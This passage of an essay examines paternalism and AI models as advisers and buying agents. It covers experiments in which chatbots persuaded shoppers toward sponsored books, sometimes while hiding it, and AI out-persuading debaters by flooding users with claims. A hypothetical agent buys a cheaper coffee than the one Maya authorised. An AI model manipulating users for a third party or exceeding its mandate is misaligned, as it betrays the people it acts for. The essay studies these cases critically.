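The hold is easier to justify because it expires on its own, while the possible loss is large and hard to reverse. Refusing the payment altogether would be harder to justify. Once the man has read the warning and had time to think, the bank should let him decide, just as Mill's onlooker should let a man who knows the danger cross the bridge.

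A person's reduced capacity to decide strengthens the case for a pause before a purchase, but it is hard for software to judge. A hundred purchases in one night might be a symptom of mania, or the buyer might be furnishing a flat. If a woman with bipolar disorder has asked her bank to hold large purchases on such nights and call her sister, the bank has a good reason to do so. If it did this to every customer with her diagnosis, it would repeat the old error of guardianship, which was to rely on a label instead of evidence about the person.

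### Children

Sunstein's test is harder to apply to children. As Infante and colleagues point out, a two-year-old really wants chocolate and will enjoy it, so a parent who limits it is not correcting a mistake. She is acting on her own view of what is good for the child. That is openly paternalistic and entirely proper, and a recommendation engine that claimed to serve the toddler's true preference would only obscure who had made the decision.

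Teenagers fall in between. Allcott and colleagues suspect that many have no settled view of how much social media is good for them, and so would have little interest in setting limits. Their experiment included nobody under 18, although the effects on participants under 30 were similar to those on older participants. Younger people may form habits more easily and notice them less, which is a reason for stronger defaults. But they may also gain more from social media, especially if they have few people like them nearby.

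Australia's 2024 law keeps under-16s off the major platforms. Allcott and colleagues think it is unclear whether no use is better for young people than unregulated use. A narrower measure would be to remove particular features. To decide which, they suggest asking whether people choosing in advance would rather do without a feature, even if they use it when it is there. Autoplay might fail this test, while a good search function would pass. Courts have begun to consider such designs too, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

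Individual limits also don't change the fact that many teenagers are online because their friends are. A 13-year-old might happily spend less time on an app if her whole class did, but be miserable if software locked out only her. An American campaign called Wait Until 8th addresses this by asking parents to promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed. A parental control app could similarly let a group of friends and their parents agree on a time when all their phones go quiet.

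## What changes when an assistant gives the advice or makes the purchase?

Limits and defaults work without discussion, but an assistant built on a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can explain its advice and revise it when someone objects. Suppose that at 22:30 Maya ignores the home page of her streaming service and asks an assistant what to watch. She mentions that she has an early meeting, and the assistant recommends a 95-minute comedy.

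### One answer instead of a list

A streaming page shows Maya dozens of titles. The company may have biased the order, but she can still see the other options. The assistant names one film, and she doesn't see the rest unless she thinks to ask. This favours substitution, because the fewer options a person sees, the more of the choosing someone else has already done. Speech makes the problem worse, since people can't skim a spoken list.

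Conversation makes it easier for an assistant to support Maya's choices. If she says that she saw the comedy last month, the assistant can take this into account in its next suggestion, whereas she might have to refuse thrillers for weeks before her streaming service adjusted its suggestions. She also states her preferences when she asks for a suggestion. MovieLens members ignored nearly every request to predict their own ratings, but Maya can mention an early meeting with no extra effort, and her viewing history wouldn't reveal it.

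The reasons an assistant gives can help someone choose, but they can also mislead. "It's short, and you have to get up early" helps Maya weigh the decision if it is true and matters to her. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any film. If a studio had paid for the recommendation, the assistant could still truthfully tell her that the comedy was short. She would then have a good reason to watch it but would be mistaken about why it was recommended.

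### Advice that someone has paid for

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

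| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

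People choosing at random among the unfamiliar books would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time. Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but when the chatbot argued for them, the rate tripled.

Labels did not significantly reduce the effect of the persuasion. A shopper can see from the label that someone is promoting the book, but she still has a persuasive case for it and no equally persuasive case for the other books. Hiding the persuasion weakened it, but shoppers still chose promoted books about twice as often as expected by chance.

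Whether anyone ended up with a worse book is less clear. The researchers picked the sponsored titles at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned what had happened, the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so few cared much which book they got. A real seller would also choose what to promote based on profit margin rather than at random.

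### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

Political persuasion is a harder test, because people often have views already. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI models moved them 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

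In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

The AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

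This complicates the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning while honest persuasion engages it. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, even though presenting them looks like an appeal to reason. A friend who wanted Maya to think a decision through would give her two or three reasons and let her consider them.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months. This matters less for a purchase, because the buyer only has to be convinced at the moment of buying.

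In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, and that Claude models were the most persuasive.

The book buyers may have been easier to persuade than people with political views. They had come for advice, probably had no firm preference, and chose on the spot. Maya is in much the same position when she asks what to watch. More than half of those who saw a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book, so disclosure doesn't necessarily make persuasion weak. But it does let people know that they are being persuaded, so they can argue back or leave.

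### People who hand over their judgment

People can also give up a decision that nobody is trying to take from them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used privacy-preserving software to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, leave a moral judgment to the assistant, or let it make a decision that should express the user's own values.

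In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write in romantic messages, and the assistant supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. They seem to have sent much of the wording unchanged. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Severe cases of false beliefs, the most common risk, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 severe cases daily. These figures describe potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what people did next. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who lets an assistant write her complaint to the gas company loses nothing she cares about, but if a man lets it write his messages to someone he is dating,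 she may not get to know him.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Developers use such ratings in training, but a person may not endorse a week later what pleased her right after an answer. Streaming companies have the same problem with viewing time. Another possible explanation in the study is that many people really do want to defer. Each explanation is probably true of some users, and developers can't tell from a thumbs up which one applies.

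### What developers tell their models

Developers publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to explain their concerns when a request conflicts with the user's broader goals, but usually to respect the user's final wishes. It also forbids them to pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and generally to favour their autonomy when they want to do something legal that endangers only themselves. It also says that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign. This is much like the test of hidden influence that Dworkin discusses.

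Under these rules, an assistant could tell Maya that a third episode would leave her with five hours' sleep, but it should then help her find the episode if she still wants to watch. This is close to soft paternalism, though it is more like what a friend would do.

The rules only work if models follow them, and other instructions can conflict with them. In the bookshop experiment, all five models promoted sponsored books when the researchers told them to, with no significant differences between them. Anthropic published its constitution after it released the Claude model in that test, so newer models may behave differently. But a shopper who has read a developer's rules still doesn't know what the shop has told the model to do.

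A dispute between OpenAI and its users shows how hard the rules are to apply. In September 2025, the company announced it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model even if the user had picked another. The month before, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT had sued the company. Later in September, subscribers who preferred the older GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users objected that they had paid for a model of their choice, that harmless emotional messages triggered the switch, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

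The switch was probably paternalistic by Dworkin's definition. It overrode users' choice without their consent, and OpenAI presented it as a protection for them, though the lawsuit may also have been a motive. One could defend the switch with Mill's bridge example, because a person in acute distress may be unable to weigh what she is doing, and the switch lasted for only one message.

The defence depends on how well software detects distress. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone in danger, and the software catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. It would switch about 11 messages in every 1,000, and ten of those would be false alarms. The policy could still be worthwhile, because most people flagged by mistake would just get a less congenial answer, while someone in danger could die if the software missed their message.

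OpenAI's silence about the switch is harder to defend. Mill's onlooker has no time to warn the man on the bridge, but OpenAI could have added a line saying that a different model had replied and why. The best argument against such a notice is that it might upset someone in crisis. But it would have explained the change to the other ten people and allowed them to contest it.

### From instruction to payment

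A purchasing agent acts on its own recommendation. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States in September 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse can read a person's email, book travel and pay with her card, and that it keeps working after she closes the app. A separate system lets it carry out low-risk tasks alone and makes it ask before anything consequential, so whether she is asked to approve an $8 bag of coffee depends on how that purchase is classified.

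Several companies have to trust such a purchase, including the shop and whoever issued the card. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a standard that Google introduced in 2025 to give them proof of what the customer approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while the customer is away:

1. The customer gives an instruction, and the agent works out what task she has in mind.
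2. The agent drafts a mandate, a digital document that sets limits on what it may buy and pay.
3. A separate screen shows her the mandate, and she signs it. This screen must run on fixed code, not a language model.
4. The agent searches, selects a product and fills a basket. The shop returns a signed statement of its contents and price.
5. The agent sends the shop and the payment companies the mandate she signed, together with its own signed approval of this basket. They check that the purchase falls within her limits.
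6. The payment goes through, and the companies issue receipts that can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the customer is present, the agent fills the basket and she then approves the exact items and price. An overview of the AP2 protocol calls this approval a "Cart Mandate" and conditions set in advance an "Intent Mandate".

Asking the customer to approve each basket leaves little room for misunderstanding, but she has to make a decision every time. A general mandate saves her that work by letting the agent decide within limits she sets. The protocol also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and it forbids the agent to use the mandate for a second basket unless the first has failed.

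### "Buy my usual coffee"

Maya tells her agent to buy her usual coffee and goes to work. She has bought the same $12 bag nine times out of ten. The agent finds a similar coffee for $8, predicts from her other shopping that she would be pleased to save $4, and buys that one.

She authorised the agent to buy one particular coffee, at roughly the usual price, from an ordinary shop. The agent had to infer from her records which coffee she meant, and doing so helped carry out her instruction. It then used a second inference to replace that instruction and buy a cheaper coffee. Even if she would love the cheaper coffee, she had not given the agent permission to buy it, just as a correct guess did not give her streaming service permission to share her records.

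The payment system might not detect that an agent is buying something other than what the user meant by "my usual coffee". Whether the purchase goes through depends on the limits the agent derived from that phrase. The table compares a broad mandate with a narrow one.

| What the agent buys | "Coffee, up to $15" | "This coffee, up to $15" | Did Maya ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual coffee at $12 | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
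| The cheaper brand at $8 | Allowed | Refused | No |
| Her usual coffee, now $19 | Refused | Refused | Doubtful, since she probably expected the usual price. |

With the broad mandate, every check succeeds and Maya still gets the wrong coffee. The AP2 specification does not cover how an agent determines what the user wants. AP2 can prove that she signed "coffee, up to $15", but not that those words expressed what she meant. In a dispute, that proof might even count against her. The screen that shows her the mandate is meant to prevent this mismatch, but it works only if she reads it more carefully than people read cookie banners.

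A narrow mandate also has drawbacks. If the shop has run out of her usual coffee, the agent has to check with her before buying another, and she may have none for breakfast. She could avoid this by adding that any medium roast under $15 will do if the usual one is sold out. That would authorise a substitute in advance, but not a swap made just to save her money.

The agent can best use its prediction by making a suggestion. It could buy Maya's usual coffee and mention that a similar one costs $4 less, so that she can switch next time. She loses $4 at most, and her next choice shows whether the prediction was right. If she often chooses by price, she might tell the agent to pick the best value from then on.

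The reason for the swap also matters. An agent that changed her coffee to save her money would be mildly paternalistic. If the maker of the cheaper brand had paid for the sale, the agent would have been working for someone else, and the $4 saving would make this harder for her to notice.

### Adverts in the conversation

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, the adverts were running in 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Under OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adverts are labelled, kept separate from the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers don't see conversations, and adverts aren't allowed to appear near subjects such as health or politics.

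OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* tells advertisers that the system selects adverts based on the topic and intent of the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it also uses some signals from the person's wider use of ChatGPT. An auction picks the winner by combining bids with relevance. A person who asks about insomnia should not see an advert for a sleep aid if the filter for health topics works, but someone who asks how to furnish a bedroom might well see one for a mattress.

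People can turn personalisation off. On the free plan they can also refuse all adverts, but they then get fewer free messages a day. This is a mild version of "consent or pay", in which people who refuse give up messages instead of money.

Separating adverts from answers has some value. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot's persuasion changed what people bought, but moving sponsored books up the list had little effect. An advert below an independent answer resembles the list placement more than the persuasion. But in September 2026 OpenAI started testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advert chat with an agent sponsored by a business. These people have chosen to talk to a seller, as they might in a shop, but the label may protect them no better than the labels on the books protected shoppers in the experiment.

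Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, distinguished search, where a person shows a clear intention, from assistants, which are meant to work on her behalf. A person who searches for coffee expects shops to compete for her attention, but she has less reason to expect that when she has asked an assistant to act for her.

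Companies can also use conversations to target adverts elsewhere. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's chats with its AI to personalise adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2025) reported that the policy would not at first apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and that users could not opt out, although Meta would automatically exclude some conversations. A coalition of 36 advocates asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop the plan, pointing out that people tell chatbots about their health and relationships (EPIC, 2025).

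Such data are more revealing than clicks. Maya's viewing history suggests that she sleeps badly, but she might tell an assistant that she does, and why. She would be telling it to get advice, not to benefit a mattress company.

Meta has made a different promise for Muse, that the agent contains no adverts and that conversations with it stay out of the company's advertising systems. Constantin points out that this is a policy rather than a technical limit, at least until Meta releases a planned version in which the company cannot see what the agent does. Until then, a customer who lets Muse read her email has to rely on Meta to keep that policy.
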